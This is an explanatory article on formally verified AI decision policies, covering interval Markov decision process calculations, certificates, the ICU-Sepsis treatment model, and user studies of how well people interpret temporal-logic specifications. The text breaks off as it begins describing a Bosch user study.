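# Human use of formally verified AI policies: explanation, optimality information and oversight

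## What a verified policy is and what its certificate says

A formally verified AI policy is a decision rule with a mathematically proved property, for instance that patients who receive the treatments it selects survive with at least a certain probability. The proof applies to a model of the situation. Computer scientists have proved such properties for simplified models of medical treatment, for aircraft collision avoidance, for robots that must reach a goal and for small video games. Their methods come from formal verification, the practice of checking software and communication protocols against precisely written requirements.

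A doctor who receives advice from a verified policy needs to know what the proof covers. Somebody also has to settle questions outside the proof: whether the proved property was the right one, who may overrule the advice, how to display it, and whether doctors decide better with it than without it. Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis*, a talk on the state of the field, described robustness guarantees as necessary for high-stakes decisions, and optimality and explanation as desirable. She also thought people would probably stay involved in the decisions, with the policy as their assistant.

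### The model and the property

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation. It may take the form of a table, a decision tree or a neural network. Most of the policies in this literature are memoryless and deterministic, meaning that the same situation always yields the same action, whatever happened earlier. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that for many objectives some policy of this kind is optimal.

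Proving anything about a policy's outcomes requires a model of what the actions do. This model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and the chosen action, so the modeller has to include in the state anything else about the past that affects them.

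In a small example with invented numbers, a patient arrives and may receive treatment A, B or C. Treatment A brings immediate recovery with probability 0.4, B with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.7. Patients who remain ill may still survive, but the exact probability is unknown. It lies between 0.75 and 0.85 after A, between 0.55 and 0.95 after B, and between 0.2 and 0.9 after C. As an MDP, the example has six states: the patient on arrival, the patient still ill after A, after B or after C, and two end states, "survived" (which includes immediate recovery) and "died". Continuing illness needs three states because later survival depends on which treatment the patient had, and the model can record that only in the state.

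The specification is the property that the proof must establish, written in a language precise enough for a computer. For this patient, suppose the property is survival with probability at least 0.80 in the worst case. In probabilistic computation tree logic, a common language for such properties, this is written P≥0.80(◇ survived), where ◇ means "eventually". The same logic can express more demanding properties, such as reaching survival without ever passing through severe organ failure. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) examines this property for sepsis patients. A model checker is a program that computes whether the model satisfies the specification, or with what probability. PRISM and Storm are the two that appear most often.

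### How a model checker computes the probability

Suppose for now that the uncertain numbers are at the midpoints of their ranges (0.80 after A, 0.75 after B and 0.55 after C) and that the policy always picks B. The model then has no choices left, so it is a Markov chain, in which chance alone determines what comes next.

The model checker attaches a value to each state, namely the probability of eventually surviving from there. "Survived" has the value 1 and "died" the value 0. The value of every other state is the average of its successors' values, weighted by their probabilities:

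V(s) = Σ P(s, π(s), s′) · V(s′)

Here π(s) is the action that the policy picks in state s, and the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The program starts with the value 1 at "survived" and 0 everywhere else, then applies the equation repeatedly. In the first round, the value of "ill after B" becomes 0.75 · 1 + 0.25 · 0 = 0.75. The arrival state gets only 0.6, because "ill after B" still had the value 0 when the round began. In the second round, the arrival state gets 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.75 = 0.90. A third round changes nothing, so 0.90 is the answer. A model with loops, in which a patient can improve and relapse, needs many more rounds, and the values approach the answer without reaching it exactly.

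To find the best policy instead of checking a given one, the program takes the highest value among the actions available at each state in every round. With the mid-range numbers, A comes to 0.88, B to 0.90 and C to 0.865, so B is best.

None of this requires a policy that people can read. COOL-MC, Gross's tool, starts at the initial state, feeds it into the policy's neural network, records the resulting action and adds only the states that action can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until none is left, then passes the finished chain to Storm. States that the policy can never reach are therefore left out of the calculation.

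### Replacing the number by a worst case

The probabilities in an MDP are usually estimated from data, and the estimates can be wrong. An interval MDP therefore gives a range for each transition probability instead of a single number, as the treatment example does for later survival. Suilen and colleagues describe the resulting calculation as a game. The policy picks an action, then an opponent, called nature in the literature, picks probabilities within the ranges to make the outcome as bad as possible. The worst-case value of an action is its lowest value over all the probabilities the model allows.

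Suilen and colleagues give a short procedure for finding the worst-case probabilities without searching through the infinitely many candidates. It ranks the possible next states from worst to best and gives each the lowest probability in its range. The probabilities must add up to 1, so it then distributes what is left over, starting with the worst state and filling each state to the top of its range before moving to the next.

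For a patient still ill after B, the probability of survival is between 0.55 and 0.95, so the probability of death is between 0.05 and 0.45. The lower bounds add up to 0.60, which leaves 0.40 to distribute. Death comes first in the ranking and its upper bound allows it to receive all 0.40, so its probability rises to 0.45 and that of survival stays at 0.55. The worst-case value of B on arrival is 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.55 = 0.82.

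The ranking hardly matters with two outcomes, but a treatment might have three: death (probability 0.1 to 0.3), a relapse that half the patients survive (0.2 to 0.6) and recovery (0.3 to 0.6). The lower bounds add up to 0.6, which leaves 0.4 to assign. In the worst case, 0.2 of this goes to death, which reaches its upper bound of 0.3, and the other 0.2 goes to relapse, which rises to 0.4. Recovery stays at 0.3. The worst-case chance of survival is therefore 0.4 · 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.50. Ranking the states from best to worst and following the same steps gives the most favourable value.

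For the three treatments in the original example the results are as follows.

| Treatment | Immediate recovery | Later survival if still ill | Overall survival | Worst case at least 0.80? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.85 to 0.91 | yes |
| B | 0.6 | 0.55 to 0.95 | 0.82 to 0.98 | yes |
| C | 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.76 to 0.97 | no |

A and B meet the specification. C fails because its worst-case value is 0.76, although it has the highest chance of immediate recovery and would have passed comfortably with mid-range numbers. A policy that maximizes the worst-case value chooses A, at 0.85, whereas B was the best choice in the calculation without ranges.

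The procedure works one state and action at a time, which assumes that the ranges are independent. In a long course of treatment they may not be. For example, a single unmeasured trait of the patient might make several drugs fail and others work better. The calculation then combines worst cases that could never occur together, so its result is still a valid lower bound but more pessimistic than necessary. Modelling the dependence directly is computationally hard. Suilen and colleagues report that evaluating a policy takes polynomial time when the ranges are independent but is NP-hard when they depend on each other across states, so no known method stays fast in all cases as models grow.

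### What the certificate contains

The certificate of a verified policy is the proved statement together with the model and the assumptions behind it. For treatment B, it would read roughly like this: in the six-state model, if immediate recovery has probability 0.6 and later survival has probability between 0.55 and 0.95, a patient who receives B survives with probability at least 0.80. The guarantee depends on these assumptions. If later survival were really 0.45, overall survival would be 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.45 = 0.78, below the threshold, even though the proof contained no mistake.

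Published proofs have similar conditions. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained decision trees to imitate neural networks, because trees are much easier to verify, and proved different properties for three tasks. For a toy version of the video game Pong, they proved that the policy never loses, assuming the ball's vertical speed stays above a minimum. Their check first found a counterexample, which they removed by making the paddle slightly longer, without changing the policy. For cart-pole, which involves balancing a pole on a moving cart, they used a polynomial approximation of the physics to compute a region from which the system returns to its goal. They limited a separate property, that the pole never falls, to the first ten time steps. For the Atari version of Pong, they proved only that small changes to the input leave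 the action the same. All of these can fairly be called verified policies, so the word "verified" alone is of almost no use to someone who has to rely on one.

Computer scientists also use "certificate" in a narrower sense, for a short proof that lets a second, simpler program check what the model checker computed. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues developed such proofs in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) because model checkers can be wrong. The causes they list are ordinary bugs, algorithms that are unsound in principle, rounding errors and faults in outside software.

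The core of their certificate is a list with one value per state. For B with the mid-range numbers, it would contain 0.90 for arrival, 0.75 for "ill after B", 1 for "survived" and 0 for "died". To confirm that 0.90 is a true lower bound, the checker tests whether each state's value is at most the weighted average of its successors' values, which takes one line of arithmetic per state. This test alone is not enough, because "died" leads only to itself, so a false value of 1 there would be compared with itself and pass. The certificate therefore also bounds the number of steps from each state to "survived", and only states with a finite bound may have a positive value. No path leads from "died" to "survived", so "died" must have the value 0.

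Chatterjee and colleagues proved the method sound in Isabelle/HOL, a program for checking mathematical proofs, and used it to generate a verified checker. They then certified the reference results of a standard benchmark collection. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to several properties at once, including conflicting ones. A hospital could in principle run such a checker itself instead of trusting the supplier's software. It would then know that the calculation is correct for the model, but not whether the model fits its patients.

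Shields and verified action sets build on the same calculations. A shield is a component that blocks or replaces actions whose computed risk exceeds a set threshold. If the threshold is a worst-case death risk of 0.20, a shield would stop treatment C and substitute A or B. A verified action set assigns each state a set of actions, and the specification holds whichever of them someone picks. In this example, the set on arrival is A and B. Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025) compute such sets, which they call multi-strategies, in *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*.

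### Three things called robustness

"Robust" appears in three different claims about policies, and a reader who takes one for another will misjudge what somebody has proved.

The property worked out above is robustness to uncertain transition probabilities. The policy receives the correct state, but the probabilities of its action's outcomes are known only to lie within certain ranges. The guarantee covers every probability within those ranges.

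Robustness to disturbed observations concerns errors in the policy's input. For example, a blood-pressure monitor may read too high, so that the policy responds as if the patient were healthier than they are. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give the example of a robot with a laser range sensor and an obstacle straight ahead. The property to verify is that the robot does not drive forward, even when the sensor is noisy. The verifier draws a small box around the true sensor reading, sized to the expected noise, and the property is false if any reading inside the box makes the robot drive forward.

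Robustness to small input changes is a property of a neural network as a mathematical function. Kwiatkowska defines a classifier as locally robust at an input if no other input within a given distance receives a different label. The definition does not consider whether the label is good, so a network that recommends C for every patient is robust at every input but fails the survival specification. A network can also meet the specification without being robust, for example by switching between A and B at the slightest change of input, since both treatments pass.

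The last two claims can coincide. In the robot example, proving that no nearby reading produces an unsafe action may amount to proving that the network's output stays the same, as Marzari and colleagues note. They also warn that a policy can be locally robust at every step and still end in an accident, because small errors accumulate over a long run.

### How large a policy can be

The number of states limits model checking of whole treatment courses or journeys. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a patient make about a billion combinations. Gross's sepsis model, which compresses some 17,000 patient records, has 717 states and 25 actions, small enough for exact answers. Interval models can be larger. In tests by Huynh and colleagues, PRISM's robust calculation took 468 seconds on a laptop for a model with 113,036 states. But the state count alone is a poor guide to running time. When Huynh and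 colleagues searched for the largest verified action set instead of a single policy, the faster of their two methods took about 3 seconds for the 113,036-state model and more than 40 minutes for another with only 567 states. COOL-MC handles memoryless policies, so taking a patient's history into account means adding it to the states, which makes the model larger.

A separate line of work verifies a neural network's decisions one at a time, without modelling the environment. According to Marzari and colleagues, it has the most mature tools. It also has an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round, in which the final ranking covered seven tools. A typical task consists of one network, one input with a permitted amount of disturbance, and a time limit. A correct answer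 earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. The organisers generally do not know the right answer in advance, so when tools disagree, a tool that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. After six rounds, Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

Proofs about a neural policy over many steps are harder still. Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for them and name scalability as the dominant bottleneck. The common response is to accept a weaker guarantee because it can take far less time to compute, a trend that *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) also records for robots. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, Marzari and colleagues report that an exact map of the inputs that lead to unsafe actions took 6,352 seconds, while a probabilistic method covered 90.5% of that region in 0.3 seconds,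 with an error of 0.06%. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method for networks with an internal memory that returns results in milliseconds on small navigation tasks. Its certificates hold up to a bounded error and with a stated level of confidence, whereas the proof in the treatment example leaves no chance that the bound is false within the model. People who read a certificate should be told which kind of guarantee it gives.

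Large modern networks still mostly cannot be verified. Some verifiers can check properties of a single output from a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. But Marzari and colleagues list transformer policies as an open problem, partly because their behaviour depends on histories of varying length, along with policies that have memory and teams of policies. Language models can also write the policies to be verified. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), a language model writes out the weights of a small, memoryless policy network number by number, and Storm then checks the result. The procedure returns only verified networks, but it may run out of rounds without finding one that satisfies the property.

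## What the guarantee leaves undecided

A correct certificate can still leave most of a treatment decision open. The proof for treatment B does not show whether the patients on a particular ward resemble the six-state model, or whether treatment A would suit one of them better. The same kinds of gap recur across certificates, so a reader can check for each in turn.

### A model estimated from records

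The probabilities in a medical model usually come from old patient records, and how those records are processed can greatly change the result. ICU-Sepsis, the model that Gross analysed, is an example. It describes intensive care for sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. In *ICU-Sepsis*, Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) built it from the records of about 17,000 patients. They cut each stay into four-hour blocks and described the patient's condition in each block with 47 features, such as vital signs and laboratory values. A clustering algorithm sorted the blocks into roughly 700 groups of similar condition, which became the states. The 25 actions combine five dose levels of intravenous fluid with five of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

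Choudhary and colleagues estimated transition probabilities by counting. If doctors gave a certain dose to 30 patients in one state and 24 of them were in a particular other state four hours later, the estimate is 24/30 = 0.80.

Estimating probabilities by counting outcomes is unreliable when a dose was rarely given. Choudhary and colleagues therefore allowed an action in a state only if doctors had used it there more than 20 times, whereas earlier work had set the cutoff at 5. The best possible policy in their model achieves a survival probability of 0.88. When they rebuilt the model with the old cutoff, the figure rose to 0.96, although only 77% of the patients in the records had survived. A model checker would have proved either figure equally rigorously, but they suspect that the policy behind the 0.96 exploits rare actions that happened to turn out well. This can easily happen by chance.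 If a step succeeds in 80% of cases, five patients in a row will all do well with probability 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, and the estimated success rate will then be 1. For twenty in a row, the probability is about 0.01. Optimization selects actions with the highest estimates, so it tends to favor those whose estimates are too high by chance.

ICU-Sepsis uses single numbers. Replacing them with ranges would reduce this problem, because a step that appears only a few times in the records would get a wide range. Ranges would not correct errors caused by missing information, though. Doctors give stronger treatment to patients who look worse to them, and some of what they notice never enters the record, so a drug given mostly to such patients will look less effective than it is. More records of the same kind would only narrow the range around a wrong number. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure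 Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes the assumption that no such hidden influences exist as "rarely true".

### Outcomes missing from the specification

The only good outcome in the formula for treatment B, P≥0.80(◇ survived), is survival. A patient who survives with permanent kidney failure counts as much as one who recovers fully, so the certificate would not change if B damaged the kidneys far more often than A. It also would not change for a patient who dreads dialysis and would accept a slightly lower chance of survival to avoid it.

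The guarantee also leaves timing open, because "eventually" sets no deadline. Choudhary and colleagues gave late survival the same weight as early survival to put survival ahead of speed. Under the best policy in their model, treatment lasts 10.99 four-hour steps on average, about seven hours longer than the 9.22 steps under their estimate of what the doctors did. Most patients would probably accept this for a better chance of survival, but the specification gives the extra hours no weight.

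Some omissions from a specification are visible only to people who know the treatment. Vasopressor doses should change gradually, because abrupt changes can cause high blood pressure or a disturbed heart rhythm. Jia, Burden and Lawton (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, pointed out that learned sepsis policies base each recommended dose only on the patient's current state. Such a policy can go from no vasopressor to the maximum and back within eight hours and still meet a survival specification.

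A formula can forbid these jumps only if the state records the previous dose, and the averaged states of ICU-Sepsis do not record it exactly. Adding it would multiply the number of states by up to five, to about 3,600. The estimates for all of them would have to come from the same 17,000 patients, so repairing the specification can make the model less reliable.

A model of one patient also leaves out resources that patients on the ward must share, such as ventilators. Büyüktahtakın (2026) notes in *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* that MDPs can be too restrictive for planning problems with complex feasibility constraints.

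### Two treatments that both pass

A threshold separates the actions that pass from those that fail, but it does not rank those that pass. A is better than B in the worst case, at 0.85 against 0.82, but B is better at the midpoints of the later-survival ranges, at 0.90 against 0.88. At those midpoints, even C, which the specification rules out, is only 0.015 below A.

Whether A or B is better depends on how well patients do if they are still ill after B. Suppose later survival after A is 0.80, the midpoint. B is then better whenever later survival after B exceeds 0.70, because 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.70 = 0.88, the same as for A. The range from 0.55 to 0.95 doesn't show how likely each value is, so B isn't necessarily the probable winner even though most of the range lies above 0.70. The midpoint is the average only if the values lie evenly around it, and a doctor who has seen B go badly in similar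 patients has some reason to think that they don't.

Someone chose the threshold of 0.80. A different threshold would change which treatments pass, but it would not determine how to rank them. All three would pass at 0.75, only A at 0.84, and none at 0.86.

### The price of caution

The worst-case policy gives everyone A. Compared with B, this saves three more patients in every hundred if the worst case is real, and two fewer if the midpoints are. Whether the policy is prudent or needlessly cautious depends on how seriously one takes the worst case, which comes from imagining an opponent. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) object in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the world is often not an opponent. Their example is a drone in uncertain wind, which does not change in response to the drone's policy. Similarly, an illness does not get worse in response to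 the doctor's choice of B.

Abate and colleagues also show that two actions can have the same worst-case value even when one is clearly better. Suppose one action leads to a desirable state with an unknown probability between 0 and 0.5, and another action always has twice that probability. If the unknown probability is 0, neither action ever reaches that state, so their worst-case values are equal. At every other value, the second action is better. They therefore require that the policy have the best worst-case value and that no other policy do at least as well under all permitted probabilities and strictly better under some. They prove that a policy meeting both conditions always exists, and their algorithm finds it with little extra computation.

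This rule only breaks ties, and A and B do not tie in the worst case, so A remains the choice between them. If A were unavailable and a further treatment D had a survival probability of exactly 0.82, B and D would tie in the worst case. The rule would then select B, which is never worse than D and may reach 0.98.

B can win only if someone accepts a lower guarantee. *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues, 2022) examines a similar trade-off for policies with noisy observations. It measures robustness by how much performance a policy loses when noise distorts its input. A policy that ignores its input, like the network that recommends C for everyone, loses nothing and so counts as maximally robust. The method therefore first sets how much performance loss to tolerate, then looks for the most robust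 policy within that limit.

A similar procedure would work for the treatments. It would keep every treatment whose worst-case value is within a set tolerance of the highest worst-case value, then choose the one with the highest midpoint value. A tolerance of 0.05 gives B and 0.02 gives A, so the treatment chosen depends on the tolerance.

### A sepsis policy that reached the optimum

A policy can also meet its specification in a way that will not carry over to new patients. Gross (2026) used COOL-MC to look for this in ICU-Sepsis, first computing what any policy could achieve in the model, then training one policy and examining how it chose its actions.

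For the first part, Gross labelled the states by clinical condition. "Severe organ failure", for instance, meant a score in the top quarter on SOFA, a scale of organ dysfunction. "High lactate" meant a top-quarter level of lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues get too little blood. The computed bounds hold for every possible policy in the model. Gross reported the upper bound only for the first three outcomes.

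| Outcome in the model | Lowest probability under any policy | Highest probability under any policy |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 0.633 | 0.8751 |
| Survival without ever having severe organ failure | 0.2986 | 0.4667 |
| Severe organ failure together with high lactate | 0.2047 | 0.4145 |
| Low blood pressure at some point | 0.5274 | – |
| Severe organ failure at some point | 0.4428 | – |
| Severe organ failure together with low blood pressure | 0.1865 | – |
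| Death without ever having severe organ failure | 0.0504 | – |
| Death without ever having low blood pressure | 0.0532 | – |

The gap between 0.633 and 0.8751 shows that treatment matters a good deal in this model. But each bound may come from a different policy, so a hospital could not count on one policy to achieve both 0.8751 for survival and 0.4667 for survival without severe organ failure. The bounds also include patients who already have severe organ failure on arrival, so 0.4428 is not the share of patients in whom treatment failed to prevent it.

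For the second part, Gross trained a neural network to imitate the best policy the model checker found, then refined it by trial and error over 25,000 simulated courses of treatment. During the refinement, a shield replaced every suboptimal action with a randomly selected optimal one. Storm computed a survival probability of 0.8751 for the finished policy, which equals the maximum.

The policy gives neither fluids nor vasopressors in 32.4% of states, and the maximum fluid dose without vasopressors in 20.4%. About 21.6% of patients survive without ever receiving either treatment. About 54% get maximum fluids without vasopressors at some point, and about 10% get the maximum dose of both.

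Gross then removed the network's inputs one at a time and recomputed the survival probability. Removing the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours lowered it the most. To check this, Gross shuffled the values of each input and measured how much the policy's choices changed. The earlier fluid dose was the most important input in 93.4% of states, and every patient in the model passes through at least one of those states. Gross concludes that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's changing condition. If so, it could fail wherever doses and patients' conditions are not related as they were in the records.

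The way Gross trained the policy makes this plausible. The network had to produce an optimal action for each of about 700 fixed patient descriptions, so it could use any input that helped distinguish them, whether or not that input reflected the illness. Still, inputs other than the most important one may also matter. Using past doses is not in itself a fault, since a policy that changes doses gradually needs them as input. Gross did not test the policy on new patients or on a second model, so the suspicion that it fails to generalize is reasonable but untested.

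No clinician used COOL-MC in the study, and Gross leaves the medical interpretation to others. It is unknown whether doctors would have spotted the reliance on earlier doses, or would have acted differently once they knew of it. The model is itself an estimate. Gross reports bounds to up to four decimal places, but changing the cutoff from 20 to 5 moved the optimum by 0.08. The records date from 2001 to 2012. Gross and Choudhary et al. both warn against using results from ICU-Sepsis to guide treatment.

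### Better models or human judgement

People make mistakes, including when they check specifications, so one could argue that all these gaps call for better models and specifications, and that human judgement would only add errors. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, cite the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warning that if we cannot interfere effectively with a machine, we had better be sure that we have given it the purpose we really want. They write that most work on safe learning tries either to get the objective right or to preserve effective human intervention, and they call for both. They argue that an agent with the wrong objective cannot be safe however good its algorithm, and that real applications must have a means of intervention, although this alone does not make a system safe.

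Better models are possible. *MIMIC-Sepsis* (Huang, Yang and Rahmani, 2025) assembles data on 35,239 patients from a newer version of the database behind ICU-Sepsis, and it covers mechanical ventilation and antibiotics, neither of which is an action in ICU-Sepsis. More patients make the effects of rare treatments easier to estimate. The data still lack anything doctors noticed but didn't write down, and finding out how much that matters would take fuller records or a randomized trial.

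Specifications can improve as well. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a cost for four dangers: poor blood supply to the tissues, failing kidneys, low blood oxygen, and high blood pressure from too much vasopressor. Two of the formulas are

blood pressure cost = min(2, max(0, (MAP − 85)/10))

oxygen cost = min(1, max(0, (60 − PaO₂)/60))

MAP is the mean arterial pressure and PaO₂ is the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood, both in millimetres of mercury. A MAP of 105 carries a penalty of 2 per step, and a PaO₂ of 30, half the threshold, carries a penalty of 0.5. A program can optimize these formulas exactly, but somebody decided to penalize the first condition four times as heavily as the second, and a doctor might well dispute that choice.

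People agree more easily about extreme cases. The clinicians in the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* identified unquestionably dangerous treatments, in particular extreme underdosing and overdosing of fluids or vasopressors. They did not know the ideal dose for a given patient, but it is well recognised that more fluid harms someone who already has too much. A specification can include such rules without controversy, though clinicians still had to supply them.

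The reply is therefore convincing for estimation errors that more data can correct and for constraints that experts agree on. Weights, thresholds and the degree of caution still require human judgement, but at an earlier stage, when there is more time and more people can take part.

In ICU-Sepsis, the best policy achieves a survival rate of 0.88, while the doctors' estimated policy and a policy that picks actions at random both achieve 0.78. The model permits only treatments that doctors used fairly often in the given state and replaces any other choice with a random one of these, so even the random policy benefits from the doctors' judgement at every step. The equal survival rates therefore do not show that doctors do no better than chance.

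Building a policy also takes a different kind of judgement from overruling it. A hospital could settle the choice between A and B once, in a guideline, without leaving it to individual doctors. The argument for letting doctors overrule the policy is that they have information available only at the bedside, such as the patient's wishes or a sign that the record has no field for. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends decision support with a clinician involved, instead of autonomous control, partly because of such unrecorded factors. Developers could add some of this information to the model, though somebody would still have to ask patients what they want. A doctor who departs from the policy because of this information may lose the guarantee, so discretion helps only if doctors can recognise when their own decision would be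 better.

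## Checking the specification with the people who will rely on it

A proof shows that a policy satisfies a formula, but not that the formula expresses what the hospital wants, and the people who can read the formula usually can't judge that. For example, it took clinical knowledge to notice that a survival specification permits dangerous jumps in vasopressor dose. Someone who knows the work therefore has to understand the property well enough to confirm that it is the right one before anyone relies on the certificate.

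Suppose the treatment example lasted several days and patients could receive B more than once. The doctors worry about kidney damage and ask for a rule that staff check the kidneys after B. A specialist writes the rule in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for statements about the order of events:

G(B → F check)

G means "always", F means "now or later", and the arrow means "if … then". Whenever a patient receives B, a kidney check has to happen at that moment or later. This looks right, but it permits a course of treatment with B on Monday, B again on Tuesday and a single check on Wednesday. It also permits a check at the same moment as the dose, before any damage could show. If the doctors wanted a separate check after every dose, the formula should have been

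G(B → X(¬B U check))

Here X means "from the next step", ¬ means "not" and U means "until", so after each dose the patient gets no more B until a check has taken place. Both formulas are reasonable translations of "check the kidneys after B". *LTLGuard* (2026), which tests small language models as translators from English into LTL, also reports that one requirement can have several plausible formulas that are not equivalent.

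### Ways of asking

The specialist could show the doctors the formula, which is exact but which most of them couldn't read. A plain-language translation is readable, but it can bring back the ambiguity that the formula removed, since a doctor who reads "a kidney check follows B" would approve either version. A decision tree presents the same logic as a series of questions (did the patient receive B, and did a check follow?) that lead to "allowed" or "not allowed".

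The specialist could also show the doctors example courses of treatment and ask which are acceptable. The doctors then don't have to read the logic, though each example covers only one case. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), a system that turns written driving rules into temporal logic, switched to examples because the rules averaged 273 words, and comparing a formula with a text that long was hard and slow. Software instead produced the shortest sequence of events that violates the formula, and human raters judged whether it broke the written rule. The raters were told to say yes only if they were sure, and the majority of three raters decided each case.

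If the raters find nothing wrong with the violating sequence, the formula is certainly incorrect. If they do object to it, the formula may still be incorrect. For example, the shortest violation of G(B → F check) is one dose of B with no check. Any doctor would agree that this breaks the rule, yet the formula still permits two doses with a single check. Violating examples can reveal only that a formula forbids too much. The doctors have to see courses of treatment that satisfy the formula to find out whether it permits too much, which is the more dangerous mistake in a safety guarantee.

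Doctors also cannot check a probability threshold by looking at individual examples. One patient's death neither satisfies nor violates "survival with probability at least 0.80", because the requirement is about many patients. Doctors can judge from examples what should count as a good outcome, but checking the threshold requires a separate question, such as whether they would accept up to 20 deaths in every 100 patients.

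Doctors can write the specification themselves and still fail to capture what they intend. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025), participants who specified how to arrange objects tended to disagree that their specification captured what they intended. Specifications that software inferred from their demonstrations were more reliable than either the formal or the written versions.

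### The capture-the-flag experiment

Computer scientists have often claimed that people can easily interpret temporal logic. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked for the evidence behind this claim in papers from 2012 to 2022. Of the 25 relevant papers they found, three cited social-science research to support it, and none had tested it on anyone but the paper's own authors.

Siu and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory then ran such a test with 62 adults. Most were volunteers from the general public, and the researchers also invited members of formal-methods groups. Participants saw starting positions in a grid-based game of capture the flag, in which the blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into a red agent. Any red agents stayed still. Participants also saw a specification that limited the blue team's plans, written in signal temporal logic, a relative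 of LTL that can also express numbers and time windows.

For each case, the participants chose one of three answers:

- The specification is valid, so every plan that satisfies it wins the game.
- It is invalid because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid because some plan satisfies it and still loses.

After an introduction and practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from 60. The specifications appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants earned $5 plus 67 cents for each correct answer, and the highest scorers received a bonus. The study involved no AI policy, but every case had an objectively correct answer.

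On average, participants got 13.6 of 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three possible answers would score 33%. Half of the 60 specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would score about 50%. With 62 participants, the standard error of the mean is about 2.6 points, so the group did clearly better than random guessing and probably slightly worse than someone who always answered "valid".

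Participants were right much more often than wrong when a specification was valid, but the reverse was true when it allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they found one winning plan, though a specification is valid only if every plan it permits wins. This error is especially serious when checking a safety property, because it leads people to approve specifications that permit failure.

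Participants preferred the English text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols cannot have been the whole problem. Longer and more deeply nested specifications were not significantly harder either, although the results leaned slightly in that direction. All the specifications were short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

Participants' confidence was almost useless for spotting their errors. They were more confident when they were right, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods were very confident both when they were right and when they were wrong. Familiarity correlated modestly with higher scores (0.28), but scores varied widely within this group.

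Earlier studies had tested only people with some training. According to Siu and colleagues, Vinter found that computer scientists trained in Z, another specification language, often relied on everyday reasoning habits, and that years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer tested students in a specification course, who interpreted symbols in Z correctly 89% of the time but incomplete operations only 63% of the time.

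In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman and colleagues asked students and researchers who knew LTL whether particular sequences of events satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment. This is not surprising, because Greenman's participants were trained and judged one sequence at a time, with only two possible answers. They still tended to have more trouble with sequences that broke the formula than with sequences that satisfied it.

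Siu told MIT News that the results were bad news for claims of interpretability in "anything close to practical system validation". This seems fair for the task he tested, but that task combined two jobs, working out which plans a specification permits and checking whether any of them loses. A computer can do the first, and even the second if someone has defined winning formally, but it cannot decide whether winning was the right goal. So the experiment shows that people are poor at deriving bad outcomes from a specification, not that they fail to recognise a bad outcome when they see one. That is a reason to have software derive the outcomes and ask people to judge each one.

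The setting also differs from a hospital, where doctors might check a specification better or worse than the participants did. Participants were new to the task and lost nothing by approving a bad specification. A doctor would know the subject and have more at stake, but might also have little time and strongly expect the system to work.

The same laboratory later tried to improve people's performance with active learning. The title of the 2024 paper by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, *STL: Still Tricky Logic (for System Validation, Even When Showing Your Work)*, suggests that the difficulty remained. No other group seems to have repeated the 2023 experiment.

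By contrast, people with no training in logic did well in *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025). They used an interface to build and interpret queries about an agent's behaviour, and the software expressed these queries in temporal logic. They improved with practice, although some had trouble with constraints. Their task was easier because they were searching for examples of a described behaviour and did not have to judge what holds for every possible plan. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that people can handle temporal logic when an interface finds examples for them.

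### Explained counterexamples at Bosch

When a system violates its specification, a model checker usually returns a counterexample, a step-by-step run that ends in the violation. People can in principle judge a concrete example like this, but it may come as a long list of variables and values. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023) examined how automotive engineers at Bosch cope with such output and whether an explanation helps.

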